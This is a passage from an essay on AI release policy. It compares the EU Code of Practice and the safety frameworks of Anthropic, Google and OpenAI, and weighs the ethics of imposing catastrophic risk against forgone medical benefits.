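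A company that signs promises to examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines risk tiers by what a model can do. It decides which tiers are acceptable, adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

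The company doesn't weigh the lives that the model might save at any step in this procedure. The closest provision is a principle that encourages precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. That principle affects how a company makes a model safe, but it doesn't allow the company to release an unsafe one because patients need it. The signatories also accept the importance of precaution where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

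The Code therefore combines a ceiling with a burden of proof, and in form it is stricter about imposed risk than about forgone benefits. But it sets no numerical limit. Each company chooses its own criteria and could allow for benefits in them without saying so. It must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification when the model goes on sale, though the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. It doesn't have to wait for the office to agree, so the company is the first to judge whether it has met its own burden of proof.

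The Code relaxes some requirements when similar risks already exist. A signatory needn't protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is fairly sensible, because a thief would gain little. A signatory can also skip some outside testing for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one whose risk it found acceptable. That is harder to defend if the risks accumulate from one release to the next.

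### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to promise something closer to a ceiling on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's safety policy, in 2023, specified the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time.

The company gave this up in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The change also started an argument about what the company had promised. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when rivals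 kept going.

In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". It promises regular reports on whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. This is the symmetrical test, since the company mentions no extra weight for harm. In the example with an agreed risk of 1%, a company that followed this test could release the system.

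Anthropic recommends a stricter rule for the industry as a whole. The burden of proof would fall on developers of very capable systems, who would have to make a strong argument that they had contained the risk of catastrophe, and third parties would judge that argument. Anthropic says it can't commit to this rule unilaterally, but it accepts parts of the rule in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

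How strict Anthropic has to be therefore depends partly on its rivals. The company may also justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the trust that helps govern it. It also promises to say when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

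Comparing a company's risk with its rivals' risks can make it look smaller than it is. Suppose rivals' systems already carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a company adds a system with an independent 1% chance. The total rises to 10.9%, which adds 72 million expected deaths, nearly as many as the company would add if the rivals didn't exist. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

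Anthropic argues that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a version of the claim that a careful company makes everyone safer by joining the race. Someone who accepts the asymmetry will still want the company to prevent much more risk than it adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

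Google has come closest to stating a multiplier. In its 2018 principles, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, Google promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Taken literally, that means k is greater than 1, but Google didn't say by how much. The benefits in the example are 1.9 times the harms, and the promise is too vague to tell whether that is enough.

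OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, relied on capability thresholds. According to Häggström, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four risk areas and used the highest rating as the overall one. A model rated high in all four areas could cause a disaster in more ways than a model rated high in only one, but both got the same overall rating. Koessler and colleagues found that these companies seemed to consider benefits as well as harms, but had no clear limit on how likely or severe a harm they would accept. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

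### Can a public rule rest on a disputed doctrine?

A regulator who delays a cure owes a reason to the patients who die because of the delay. Some liberal philosophers, most famously John Rawls, hold that citizens with different religions and philosophies must all be able to accept that reason. This demand for public justification would rule out a law against working on Sundays if its only basis were that God commands rest. A consequentialist patient could object that the asymmetry is no better a basis for a delay that might kill her, since she rejects it and philosophers have argued about it for decades without agreeing.

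But the asymmetry is much less sectarian than the Sunday law. People of every religion and none think that pushing someone into a river is harder to justify than not jumping in to rescue someone. Citizens already give many of the reasons for that judgement when they object to being operated on without consent. A government can rely on these reasons without deciding whether Quinn or Woollard explains them better.

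People do, however, share the belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it, though hardly anyone has a view on whether it is three times or 300 times worse. A rule that needs only this shared belief, such as a burden of proof on the developer, is therefore easier to justify in public than a multiplier of 1,000. A very low ceiling on risk is hard to justify publicly unless the regulator can support it with something besides the asymmetry.

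Adding up lives is a moral position, though supporters of the symmetrical test may say that it is the natural choice when people disagree, because it counts every life equally and adds nothing else. A healthy woman who faces a 1% chance of death can reasonably deny that other people's cures make it acceptable for a company to put her in danger. Whoever applies the test must also decide whether to count lives or years of life, and whether future generations matter. Koessler and colleagues observe that the choice of criterion for acceptable risk may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, and that people rarely make this explicit.

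A better argument for the symmetrical test is that it leaves officials less room to manipulate the result. An official who dislikes AI companies can raise the multiplier k until a release fails the test, and one who likes them can lower it. The advantage is real but small while the risk estimates themselves differ by a factor of 200.

If no design is neutral, it matters who chooses. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds, and better incentives, because the danger falls mostly on people outside the company. An elected legislature has an even stronger claim to set them, since voters can remove it. But even a legislature needs a rule for the period before it decides. If companies may go ahead in the meantime, a catastrophe could make the vote pointless, but if they must wait, then on the example's figures about 30 million people who could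 have been saved will die in each year of debate.

### Strictness without the asymmetry

One reason to prefer the interim ban is that a government can lift it, whereas extinction is permanent. This reason doesn't depend on who causes which deaths, and it can outweigh a favourable cost-benefit calculation.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the system in the example carries a risk of only 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it carries a risk of 20%. The overall risk is about 1.1%. Compared with waiting five years, releasing now saves 148 million people and causes 88 million expected deaths, a net gain of about 60 million lives, so the symmetrical test permits it. But suppose a year of research would reveal which risk is correct. If the company waits for the result and then releases the system early only if the risk is 0.1%, the net gain is about 106 million lives. A consequentialist should therefore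 wait the year, even though releasing the system immediately would do more good than harm.

The argument depends on the company learning something during the delay. If it waits a year, learns nothing and releases the system anyway, the net gain falls to about 31 million. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible. So irreversibility supports pausing to gather evidence, but it doesn't support keeping a ceiling in place when there is nothing left to learn.

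Another reason some regulators are stricter about large accidents is that they count one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N². An accident that kills 1,000 people must therefore be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills ten, although it kills only 100 times as many. Such a formula would justify an extremely low ceiling on extinction risk. But a patient might ask why her death should count for less because she dies alone rather than with everyone else. The best answer is probably that extinction also destroys things that separate deaths do not, including every future generation.

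Developers' bias is a different reason for strictness. Once companies have estimated a risk, they have strong incentives to decide that it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think that setting a threshold in advance helps to prevent this, but they admit that it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If regulators learned that companies typically report a tenth of the true risk, they should multiply the reported figure by ten. This would have the same effect on the calculation as giving harm done ten times the weight, but it would correct a factual error rather than treat harm done as worse than harm allowed.

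Independent assessment would make the correction unnecessary, as long as the assessors saw the evidence and had no bias of their own. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step towards a disaster, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside assessor, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This doesn't prove bias, because competent people can read the same evidence differently. Anthropic itself seems unsure whether its models have met its thresholds. Zinner notes that the company announced it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research one day after it published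 an assessment, which it called "uncertain", that its newest released model had not.

Accountability supports strictness too. Someone injured by a faulty car can sue the manufacturer, and that prospect makes manufacturers careful. After an extinction nobody could sue, so rules have to prevent the harm beforehand. Koessler and colleagues similarly think that thresholds for AI developers may be especially justified where a single event could cause enormous harm and nobody downstream could be held accountable for it. A government that delays a cure does have to answer for the delay, at least to the patients and relatives who can still vote. But accountability is a better argument for requiring public authorisation than for any particular level of risk, because a legislature that approved a 1% risk would have answered to its voters before the release.

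These other grounds can justify much of what the asymmetry's defenders want, including the burden of proof and an independent judge, as long as the risk is uncertain and the company controls the evidence. They are weaker when everyone agrees that the risk is 1%. Suppose independent assessors have established that figure, they would learn nothing more by waiting another year, and the legislature has left the decision to a regulator. If the regulator counts only people now alive, and counts a life the same however it ends, the only remaining reason to forbid the release is that the company must not cause 80 million expected deaths to prevent 149 million.
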